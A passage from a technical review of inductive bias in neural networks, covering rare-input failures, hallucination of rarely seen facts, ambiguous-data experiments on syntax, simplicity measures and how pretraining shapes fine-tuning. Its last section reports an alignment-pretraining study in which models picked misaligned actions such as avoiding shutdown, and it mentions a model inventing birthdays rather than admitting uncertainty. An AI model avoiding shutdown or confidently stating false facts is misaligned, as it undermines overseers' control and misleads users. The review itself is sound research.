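Functional non-identifiability, described in the previous section, applies only to prompts that the source never produces. Reizinger and colleagues also define a weaker condition that covers rare prompts. A property of a distribution is ε-non-identifiable if another distribution within a KL divergence of ε lacks it. In the threshold calculation, the divergence between the right and wrong hypotheses is qδ. So n examples provide at most about nε bits of evidence against a wrong hypothesis within ε of the right one, and if k is larger than nε, the prior outweighs the evidence.

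Their example is in-context learning, a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt. Given several names paired with nationalities and then a new name, the model should answer with a nationality. The proof uses a simplified source of text from earlier work by Xie and colleagues, in which a hidden Markov model generates each document according to a hidden concept. A prompt consists of m input–output examples for the same concept, each followed by a delimiter, and then a test input. Xie and colleagues had proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that matches this source exactly gives the right answer once m is large enough.

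Reizinger and colleagues start from this ideal model and change only its final answer to prompts of this form. They add the probabilities of the two most likely answers and split the total almost equally between them, giving slightly more to the runner-up, so that the altered model's first choice is wrong.

This adds very little to the loss. The ideal model gives any answer at most about twice the probability that the altered model does, so the extra loss is at most about one bit each time such a prompt occurs. The prompts are also rare, because the delimiter has to appear at exactly the right position m times. If each appearance has a probability of at most c, then

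KL(ideal ‖ altered) ≤ cᵐ × about 1 bit

Since c is below 1, the right-hand side shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer. So for any ε, however small, if the prompt is long enough, a model can be within ε of the ideal one and still fail at in-context learning.

If c is 0.1 and the prompt has 20 examples, the divergence is at most about 10⁻²⁰ bits. A trillion documents would provide at most about 10⁻⁸ bits of evidence against the altered model, so almost any prior could outweigh it. If the prompt had five examples, the same number of documents could provide up to about 10 million bits.

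The proof shows that nearly perfect prediction does not guarantee in-context learning, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce the altered model. That model fails only on prompts with one particular number of examples, and each number needs its own altered model. A bias toward simple rules would strongly disfavor a model that learned from 19 examples but failed with 20. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that, among the many models with nearly the same loss, inductive bias leads training to those that learn in context. Real text may also provide more evidence than their source does, since lists, tables and pages of questions and answers resemble such prompts.

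### Remembering a single bit

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) found that transformers can also fail on rare inputs when the correct rule is very simple. Its artificial strings alternate between instructions and bits. "Write" stores the next bit, "ignore" means the next bit doesn't matter, and "read" must be followed by the most recently stored bit. After "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the next bit must be 1.

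Each string had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions. In the training strings, about 80% of the instructions were "ignore", and "write" and "read" made up 10% each. The researchers then tested the models on sparse strings with 98% "ignore" instructions and dense strings with only 10%. The training source could in principle produce any of the test strings, but some patterns that are common in them are extremely rare in the training data. At a typical position in a training string, the chance that the previous 50 instructions were all "ignore" is about 1 in 70,000. For 100 instructions it is about 1 in 5 billion, compared with 13% in the sparse strings. The 16 million released training strings should contain a few thousand reads that follow 50 "ignore" instructions in a row, and probably none that follow 100.

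An input can have a positive probability and still be absent from a very large training set. The training set then provides no direct evidence about that input, just as if the source could never produce it.

The transformers seemed to learn the task perfectly when tested on new strings from the same source as their training data. But they made scattered errors on the sparse and dense strings, and the number of errors varied greatly between random seeds and even between checkpoints of one run. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, despite training on a twentieth as many strings.

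This failure reflects inductive bias. Capacity was not the problem, because the researchers' standard transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters, and they proved that a transformer with two layers can represent the correct solution. Missing information can't fully explain the errors either, because the LSTM needed less data from the same source to find a rule that worked everywhere.

One possible cause of a transformer's errors is that its attention mechanism takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, so in a long string the weight on the right token can become too diluted. Training the network to concentrate its attention cut errors by about a factor of ten, but the network sometimes attended to the wrong "write" instruction. Across 10,625 transformers with different settings, no change to the architecture or training method reliably removed all errors.

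Training on a mixture that included many sparse and dense strings worked best, and in 6 of 25 runs the researchers detected no errors. Using more ordinary strings, longer training or larger networks helped far less. This is what we would expect from the threshold, because ordinary data contains almost no relevant strings, and doubling it still leaves very few.

Language models with around 10 billion parameters also made occasional errors on flip-flop tasks written in ordinary words. Liu, Ash and colleagues suspect the same weakness causes some of the reasoning errors people see in practice, but they did not test this.

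### Facts with few supporting documents

Learning an arbitrary fact shouldn't require much evidence. Suppose a Bayesian learner assigns equal probability to each of a person's 365 possible birthdays, and treats documents as giving the correct birthday 90% of the time and a random date otherwise. After one document, it assigns 90% probability to the stated date. A second, independent document with the same date raises this to more than 99.99%.

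Language models often fail to answer questions about facts that appear in only a few of their training documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

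The two names had to occur in the same document. For questions with fewer than five joint mentions, the number of documents that mentioned only one name no longer predicted accuracy. Even the number of joint mentions overstates the evidence, because only a third of the documents that the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. Ten documents that mention both names would include about three that give the answer, which should be plenty for the ideal learner.

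Human accuracy on a second set of questions was highest for those with few relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those with few, which the first model had already answered poorly.

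When several documents give the answer, missing information can't be the main reason a model fails. Larger BLOOM models did better on rare facts, so limited capacity is a likely cause, although a larger network may also learn more from each document. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. The researchers extended that trend and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to answer questions about rare facts competitively. This estimate assumes the training methods of 2022. Giving the model a relevant document along with the question was more promising, because the model then doesn't need to have stored the fact.

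A small experiment in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) also suggests that models can leave information in their training data unused. Kocur trained transformers of different sizes on 1.34 billion tokens of Polish text printed before 1918, then tested them on factual questions. The model with 16 million parameters gave the right answer the highest probability on 7.6% of the questions, compared with 23% for the model with 204 million.

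But storage space alone doesn't seem to be enough. Kocur also added lookup tables indexed by the last two or three tokens, which roughly doubled the number of parameters. The tables lowered the loss at every size but didn't consistently improve quiz accuracy, which rose by 5 percentage points in the model with 107 million parameters and fell by about 1 point in the one with 204 million. The tables may be a poor place to store facts that connect words further apart.

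### Facts seen only once

Neither a larger model nor a better inductive bias can recover an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, that is missing from the training data. The number of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many are missing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should make up at least about 20% of birthdays.

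The argument relies on a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. The chance that the next statement from the same source gives the birthday of someone not yet in the collection is about 20%. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur, must assign about that much probability to birthdays of people not in the collection. But it has no information about which dates are right, and each person has 364 wrong ones, so most of the birthdays it generates for these people will be false.

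The facts that appear once are thus mainly a way to measure how many others are missing. A model could memorize every one of them and still be subject to the bound. An earlier version of the result, by Kalai and Vempala, has roughly this form:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The argument doesn't depend on the architecture, but it assumes that true statements are only a tiny fraction of the plausible ones. *Innovation* (2026) states this condition formally. The condition fails for a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, so a guess has an even chance of being right.

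A model can also avoid the error by saying that it doesn't know. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Missing information explains why the model couldn't give the right date, but the researchers attribute such guesses largely to later training and testing, since most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

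Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained simple bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements listing a film's actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed well below 100% partly because miscalibration, which is subtracted in the bound, also rose.

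Some of these errors come from the architecture's restriction bias rather than from missing information. A bigram model can attach the wrong director to a film because it predicts each item from only the previous one, and Miao and Kearns report that models that used more of the preceding items hallucinated less.

They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. In fine-tuned language models, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight setups. The repeated examples contain no new facts, but they make the model overconfident about what it has learned well, so it generates fewer statements about things it hasn't learned.

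*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept is and how often models invent identification codes for it. This seems to contradict the link between rarity and error, but the study estimated frequency from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not from the models' training data. A disease can be common in such summaries even if its code hardly ever appears next to its name. The relevant examples are documents that give the name and the code together, which the study did not count.

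## Which rule a network learns when the data allows several

Researchers can find out which rule an inductive bias selects by training a network on examples that fit two rules, then testing it on examples where the rules give different answers. In this ambiguous-data design, the training data gives no direct evidence about which rule to use on the test examples. The test inputs are often ordinary grammatical sentences, unlike the impossible prompts in the rule-extrapolation experiments.

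### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving "does" to the front. Two rules describe this. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Here both rules move the same word, but they disagree about "My walrus who doesn't sing does move":

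| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Linear | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on this task and four similar ones. For English questions, the training set had 50,000 pairs of statements and questions that fit both rules, plus 50,000 statements that the network only had to copy. The researchers then tested whether the network got the first word of the question right for 10,000 statements for which the rules give different answers. A network scores 0% if it follows the linear rule and 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule.

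They compared five training objectives. In language modeling, the network predicts every token of the statement and then of the question. Two other objectives train it only on the output sentence, another trains it to choose the correct auxiliary from a short list, and the last trains it to fill in hidden auxiliaries. Networks trained with any of the five were nearly always right on new ambiguous examples, but only language modeling led to high scores for the hierarchical rule on all five tasks. On English questions, it averaged about 76% over five random seeds. The best alternative averaged 60% after they varied the networks' size.

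The training objective acts as an inductive bias and also changes which parts of the data a network has to predict. Some of the statements that the network is trained to copy have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the walrus example. A language model has to predict "does" from "my walrus" across that clause, whereas a network trained only on the output can copy the word from the input. This probably explains part of the difference in results between the objectives.

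Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested the effect of such statements directly. They kept the ambiguous questions the same, changed only the statements the models had to copy, and trained language models with 50 random seeds on each version. None of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule when no statement had a clause in the middle, but most did when every statement had one. All the models were perfect on new ambiguous questions.

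The statements also had to be varied. Each training set contained 50,000 statements. When these were built from fewer than five sentence structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule only to those structures. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the models reliably learned the general rule.

These experiments illustrate the conditional prior p(g | f) from the section on inputs the training data never contains. The training data contains no questions that distinguish the rules, but what a network learns from other sentences affects which rule it uses.

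### Both rules in one network

A network can contain both rules even if its answers mostly follow one. Ahuja and colleagues examined a language model after 15,000 training steps, when it scored 30% on the questions that separate the rules. Without changing any weights, they searched for sets of attention heads that would follow one rule when the other heads were switched off. One set scored 100% on those questions. Another scored 0% on them but answered every ambiguous question correctly, as the linear rule would.

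The search used 1% of the test questions, so it could have created the rules instead of finding them. This is less likely because the same search on untrained networks reached only 25%, the level of chance. Both sets of heads remained in the model throughout training, even as its answers moved closer to the hierarchical rule. When the researchers added training questions that fit only the hierarchical rule, the set that followed the linear rule disappeared. In networks with one attention head per layer, the search found neither rule, although these networks averaged about 70% on the test.

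Data that rules out an alternative rule can change the network's internals as well as its answers. A network trained on ambiguous data still contained the linear rule after it had mostly stopped using it.

### Weighing fit against simplicity

The hierarchical rule seems harder to state, but Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language models prefer it because it is simpler when a model has to account for whole sentences instead of only choosing a verb. They tested this on a task in which the verb has to agree either with its subject (the hierarchical rule) or with the nearest noun (the linear rule).

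They wrote a grammar for each rule. The hierarchical one was context-free, so it could build phrases inside other phrases. The linear one was regular, so it built a sentence from left to right and tracked only its current state. The context-free grammar needed 38 production rules to cover 120 types of training sentence, and the regular grammar needed 63.

The researchers then calculated a Bayesian posterior, using a prior that favors shorter grammars. They included two extreme grammars for comparison. The flat grammar lists every training sentence type, and the one-state grammar lets any kind of word follow any other. The numbers below are natural logarithms, so values closer to zero are better, and the last column gives the posterior up to a constant:

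| Grammar | Prior | Fit to data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |

The context-free grammar has the best total because it is much shorter than the regular grammar and fits the data almost as well. Transformers trained on these sentence types almost always chose the verb that agrees with the subject. With only 12 sentence types, the one-state grammar has a better total than the context-free or the regular grammar, and transformers showed no preference between the two rules.

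The agreement between the grammars and the transformers is encouraging, but the size of the context-free grammar's lead depends on how the researchers wrote the grammars. When they shortened both main grammars with an automatic search, that lead fell from 229 nats to 67 on the larger dataset. Changing the prior's parameters did not alter the ranking.

The result also depends on what counts as an observation. The calculation counts each sentence type once, but the transformers trained on 50,000 sentences, about 417 for each type. If every sentence counted, the flat grammar would fit the data better than the context-free grammar by about 27,000 nats. That far exceeds its 4,200-nat disadvantage from the prior, so the flat grammar would have the higher posterior probability. Yet the flat grammar can't produce any new sentence type, while the transformers handled new types well. They behaved like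 a Bayesian learner that ignores repetition, and the calculation doesn't explain why. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation and did not show that transformers contain these grammars.

### Changing a network's prior

The question experiments changed the data or the training objective. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the prior and kept the data and architecture fixed.

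The researchers trained networks to learn Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer for every combination of input bits. With seven bits, there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They trained each network on 64 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set.

The networks used tanh units, whose output is an S-shaped function of their input. The prior of such networks depends strongly on σ_w, the spread of the random starting weights. A small spread puts the network in an ordered regime, where similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, while a large spread puts it in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The researchers varied σ_w from 1 to 8. They measured a function's complexity by how well a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated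 patterns, could compress the list of its 128 outputs.

Networks with σ_w = 1 generalized well when the target function was simple. Networks with σ_w = 8 also fit the training data perfectly but generalized much worse on the same targets. The networks with σ_w = 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually learned more complex ones. Both generalized poorly on very complex targets.

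The chaotic networks still strongly favored simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that random weights at σ_w = 8 produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. This wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, since the number of functions grows roughly as 2^K, where K is their complexity in bits. If each function's prior probability falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions with 100 bits of complexity have about 65,000 times the total probability of those with 20 bits. A learner can therefore be more likely to learn any given simple function than any given complex one and still usually learn a complex one.

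The experiment also shows how data and prior combine. Averaged over training sets of m examples, the posterior for a function f is approximately

P(f | data) ∝ P(f) × (1 − ε)^m

where ε is the fraction of all inputs on which f is wrong. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits a training set of 64 examples only about once in 850 tries by this approximation. As m grows, the data therefore concentrates the posterior on functions close to the target. Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity and used this formula to predict which ones SGD would find. The predictions matched the main pattern for both values of σ_w, which supports their view that the change in the prior caused the change in generalization.

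The same trend appeared on images of digits and everyday objects, where larger σ_w and deeper networks gave higher test error. The networks were small, fully connected classifiers trained on sets of 1,000 and 5,000 images. The results show that the prior can matter a great deal when data is limited, but they don't measure how strong the effect is in a language model.

### A bias toward low degree

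Mingard and colleagues chose their training inputs at random. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, removed one part of the input domain from training completely and asked which function networks learn on that part.

They wrote each input bit as +1 or −1, which makes it possible to express any Boolean function as a weighted sum of products of the inputs. The function's degree is the number of inputs in its largest product. Suppose the target is x₁x₂, which has degree 2, and the training data never includes the case where both bits are −1. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 has degree 1 and agrees with the target on every remaining input:

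| x₁ | x₂ | Target x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (never in training) | +1 | −3 |

Abbe and colleagues embedded this task in 15-bit inputs, with most of the bits irrelevant. The training data included every input outside the missing case, three quarters of the total. Transformers learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, so their output for the missing case was near −3, a value that never occurred in training.

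The function they learned is the minimum-degree interpolator. Among all functions that fit the training data, it puts as little weight as possible on the highest-degree products, then as little as possible on the next highest, and so on. Abbe and colleagues proved that random features models, in which only the last layer learns, approach this solution as the numbers of features and input bits grow. They also proved narrower results for two kinds of linear network. Ordinary fully connected networks had a weaker bias and kept some higher-degree products.

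Even transformers do not always learn the minimum-degree solution. The main experiments used transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models use causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. A further experiment tested causal attention on a product of two bits, one of which was always +1 during training. The minimum-degree solution ignores the constant bit. In two of eight arrangements, causal transformers without position embeddings (added signals that mark where each token is) gave the full product about half the weight. With position embeddings, only one arrangement clearly departed from the minimum-degree solution, giving the full product a weight of 0.17.

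The bias can also disappear when the input has no irrelevant bits. A transformer almost learned the product of four bits, one of them constant in training, when the input contained only those four. With a few irrelevant bits added, it learned the low-degree solution instead. All these networks output a single number instead of predicting text, so the results can't establish that language models have the same bias.

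### When chance picks the rule

An inductive bias is stable if it leads to the same rule in every training run. If the rule depends on the random starting weights or the order of the examples, the outcome is path-dependent. In that case, a single trained model is weak evidence of what another run would have learned.

In a well-known early example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT, a masked language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. On new examples from the same source as the training data, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

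They then tested the models on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first doesn't imply the second, but a model that relies on shared words will answer that it does. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The models varied mostly on pairs that shared all their words in a different order, and were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in this second test.

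McCoy and colleagues suggested that the training loss has many minima that are equally attractive to a learner with weak biases. Later work supports part of this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the models that relied on shared words and those that generalized better in separate low-loss regions.

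The data can also affect whether an outcome is stable. In the question experiments by Qin and colleagues, all 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule when no training statement had a clause in the middle. When the training set mixed statements with and without such a clause, the runs that settled down scored close to either 0% or 100%, so which rule they used depended on chance. Other runs kept switching between the rules during training, even though their accuracy on ambiguous questions stayed perfect, so their result also depended on when training stopped.

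Inductive bias can affect which rule a network learns even when the result varies between runs. If 80% of runs learn one rule and 20% learn another, the bias sets the probability of each rule, though the result of any single run depends on chance. Samples from a Bayesian posterior would also vary if the posterior were split between two rules, so path dependence alone isn't evidence against the Bayesian description of training.

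Showing that a bias is stable takes many runs. If five independent runs all learn the same rule, each run could still have up to a 45% chance of learning the other one, at 95% confidence. If 50 runs all agree, that limit falls to about 6%. An average can also hide differences between runs. Ahuja and colleagues' average of 76% could mean that every run got about three quarters of the questions right, or that some runs learned the hierarchical rule perfectly and others mostly failed to learn it. They report that at least one run reached 100%.

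*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that such splits can explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In its experiments, performance on some tasks, including grammatical generalization, fell into two clusters when models were trained with different random seeds. Increasing a model's size may only raise its chance of landing in the better cluster, but if researchers train just one model of each size, the change looks like a sudden jump.

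In pretrained language models, the effect of the random seed depends on what researchers measure. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly followed the same course across seeds, with a few outliers.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used KL divergence to compare the predictions of models trained from five random seeds at each model size. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, when they began to use context, they became less alike, even though every model's loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest hardly did.

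Models trained with different seeds converged on similar predictions for frequent tokens, but their predictions for infrequent tokens differed more at the end of training than at the start. They were similar at the start only because untrained models give every token nearly the same probability. The result still fits the account of coverage in earlier sections, since differences between runs persisted mostly where data was scarce. However, the study grouped tokens by frequency, which is an imperfect measure of coverage because a common token can also appear in a rare context.

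Larger models can also vary across seeds on some measures but not others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of briefly training 3-billion-parameter models on the k-Shuffle Dyck bracket language before ordinary pretraining. Over three seeds, this extra training raised average accuracy on downstream tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Its effect on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A single run would have given a good estimate of the average accuracy gain but could have given the wrong sign for the effect on grammar.

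None of these experiments shows whether the starting weights or the order of the data matters more, because each new seed changed both. Data order can matter when it is chosen deliberately. Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network to multiply 30 bits, starting with examples that had few −1s and gradually adding the rest. The network learned the function, but the same network failed when given up to 100,000 examples in ordinary order.

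### What "simple" means

Researchers often explain these results by saying that networks prefer simple functions. But researchers use at least four measures of simplicity, and these can rank the same functions differently.

Description length is, in theory, the length of a function's shortest program, but nobody can compute that in general. Changing the programming language can also change this length by up to a constant, which doesn't matter for very long descriptions but can reverse the order of two rules whose descriptions differ by only a few bits. Practical substitutes can miss short programs. For example, a short program can generate the binary digits of pi, but a Lempel–Ziv method rates them as complex because it finds few repeated patterns in them.

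A smooth function changes little when its input changes slightly. Abbe and colleagues relate their low-degree bias to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones. Degree plays a similar role for Boolean inputs. But a preference for smooth or low-degree functions can conflict with a preference for functions with short descriptions. The product of 15 bits can be described in a few words, yet it has the highest possible degree, and flipping any bit reverses the output. A sum of the same bits with arbitrary weights has degree 1, but describing it fully requires listing every weight.

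Parameter volume is how much of a network's parameter space produces a function. Unlike the other three, it depends on the network as well as the function. When Mingard and colleagues increased σ_w, the share of random networks that computed each function changed, even though the functions' description lengths stayed the same. The learning coefficient is also based on volume, but it measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum, so the two measures needn't agree.

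Only functions with short descriptions can fill much of the parameter space, but some of them may still fill little of it. Training can also fail to find a function with a short description, as transformers' errors on the flip-flop task show.

Which rule is simpler also depends on what the description has to cover, even if the sentences are the same. As an instruction for forming questions, the linear rule "move the first auxiliary" is shorter than any rule that refers to main clauses. For a model that has to generate whole sentences, a hierarchical grammar, which nests phrases, is shorter because it can reuse the same production rules in many places.

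Explaining what networks learn by appealing to simplicity is circular if a function counts as simple because networks learn it. A measure of simplicity has to predict the outcome in advance, and this also applies to arguments about whether training favors simple goals. Experiments can test measures that make different predictions. In the task with the missing case, x₁x₂ is at least as short as x₁ + x₂ − 1, but transformers learned the second function, as a preference for low degree predicts. That preference didn't predict the result of another experiment that Abbe and colleagues cite, in which transformers learned a Boolean AND of all their input bits. Zhou and colleagues, who ran that experiment, conjecture that the transformers learned the function with the shortest program in RASP-L, a language designed to describe what transformers compute easily.

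## How pretraining becomes the prior for later training

Most of the networks in the previous section started from random parameters, so their inductive bias came from the architecture and the training method. Fine-tuning a language model starts from its pretrained parameters, which makes what the model learned in pretraining part of its inductive bias for the next stage.

### Updating in two stages

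A Bayesian learner can take its data in two batches, using the posterior from the first as the prior for the second. If we measure odds in bits, as in the calculation for rare inputs, the contributions add up:

log₂ (final odds) = log₂ (initial odds) + bits from pretraining + bits from fine-tuning

Suppose the architecture favors hypothesis A over B by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, and the pretraining text provides 30 bits of evidence for B. Fine-tuning then starts with odds of about a million to one in favor of B. If the fine-tuning data fits both hypotheses equally well, those odds don't change, and the bias learned from text still outweighs the one built into the architecture. To reverse the preference, the fine-tuning data would have to provide more than 20 bits of evidence for A.

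Fine-tuning usually covers far fewer situations than pretraining. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models on 550 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on about 4 billion tokens of conversation. Fine-tuning provides little or no evidence on many questions about a model's behavior, so the odds of competing hypotheses stay close to where pretraining left them. If neither stage distinguishes the hypotheses, the architecture's original preference still decides between them.

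Fine-tuning fits this Bayesian picture only loosely. Gradient descent starts from a single setting of the parameters, so the model's "prior" is better understood as how easily training can reach different solutions from there. A Bayesian learner also keeps all its earlier evidence and reaches the same conclusions whatever the order of the data, whereas fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a network learned before (catastrophic forgetting). Training with rewards is even less like Bayesian updating, because it pushes the model toward outputs that score well instead of fitting it to a body of text.

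Pretraining text rarely contains examples of the fine-tuning task itself. If the task is to sort sentences into two classes, the model can learn from this text which features of a sentence usually matter, but not which label goes with which sentence.

### From surface features to grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how this kind of bias grows with the amount of pretraining. They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a masked language model closely related to BERT, from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa model, which had trained on about 30 billion words.

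They then fine-tuned every model on 20 classification tasks that used the ambiguous-data design. Each task paired a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In one task, every sentence labeled 1 had its main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the", while sentences labeled 0 had neither. The test sentences had one feature without the other.

The models learned to represent grammar long before they tended to rely on it. Most could use either the linguistic or the surface feature when the training data was unambiguous, even after little pretraining, although those with less than 100 million words of pretraining handled two of the four linguistic features poorly. But when the data was ambiguous, models with up to a billion words of pretraining mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public RoBERTa followed the linguistic feature with any regularity, and it still used the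 surface feature much of the time.

Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a few of the 10,000 or so training examples with sentences that fit only the linguistic feature, and looked for the point at which most models switched to it:

| Words of pretraining | Disambiguating examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch incomplete even with 100 |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
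| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Switch partly complete with none |

These numbers roughly measure k, the strength of the prior's preference in the threshold calculation. If every disambiguating example provides the same amount of evidence, increasing pretraining from a million words to a billion reduced the preference for surface features by more than two-thirds.

The averages hide large differences between features. The public RoBERTa usually ignored the word "the" even when that word predicted the label perfectly. Most models also made little use of sentence length, however little pretraining they had, but they strongly preferred to classify sentences by capitalization. In the task that paired capitalization with irregular past-tense verbs, the public model needed 10 disambiguating examples to use the verbs, and the models pretrained on 100 million or a billion words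 needed 100.

All the models were fine-tuned on the same data, so the differences came from pretraining, although a few dozen fine-tuning examples could often override them. However, the models differed in more than the amount of pretraining text. Warstadt and colleagues considered smaller networks for the smaller datasets to avoid overfitting, and the public RoBERTa also trained on news and web pages that the other models lacked. Some of the trend may therefore come from network size or the type of text.

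### The same outputs can hide different biases

Testing a pretrained model's outputs doesn't fully reveal the bias it brings to fine-tuning. Different parameter settings can compute the same function, which Reizinger and colleagues call parameter non-identifiability. This was harmless for the coin whose probability of heads was the product ab, but it can matter once training resumes, because gradient descent acts on the parameters and can change two models with identical outputs in different ways.

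A model with three parameters is enough to see this. Let its output be a × b₁ on one topic and a × b₂ on another. The three models below all give an output of 1 on both topics. We then fine-tune each with one small gradient step, using data from the first topic only:

| Shared parameter a | Separate parameters b₁ and b₂ | Change on topic 2, relative to topic 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.99% |
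| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

The step changes a in proportion to b₁, and b₁ in proportion to a. When b₁ is large, most of the change is in the shared parameter a, so the model's output on the second topic changes almost as much as its output on the first. When a is large, nearly all of the change is in b₁, and the output on the second topic hardly changes. No test of the models' outputs before fine-tuning could have distinguished them.

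Reizinger and colleagues cite a related experiment by Liu, Xie and colleagues, who copied a small transformer into a larger one without changing the function it computed. This showed that the larger architecture could represent the small model's solution, but ordinary training led it to a flatter solution with the same pretraining loss. After fine-tuning, accuracy on a later task differed by 10%. The data was the same, so the difference came from the architecture and optimizer. Equal loss is a weaker condition than identical outputs, so the experiment only approximates the case in the table.

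### Pretraining on text about AI

Warstadt and colleagues studied grammar, but the same question applies to a model's conduct. Pretraining text includes many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to safety research, and in many of them the AI deceives people or seeks power. Tice and colleagues tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when its prompt describes it as an AI assistant.

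Researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture. One trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the third, they added documents about AI systems behaving badly, and for the fourth, documents about AI systems behaving well. The added documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. Other language models had written them as news articles, research papers, stories and lecture transcripts.

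The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated documents about similar situations, on average about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

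| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the better test of generalization, because the added documents covered the situations in the first column very thoroughly. Only the positive documents had an effect that carried over to new situations. Adding positive text also worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

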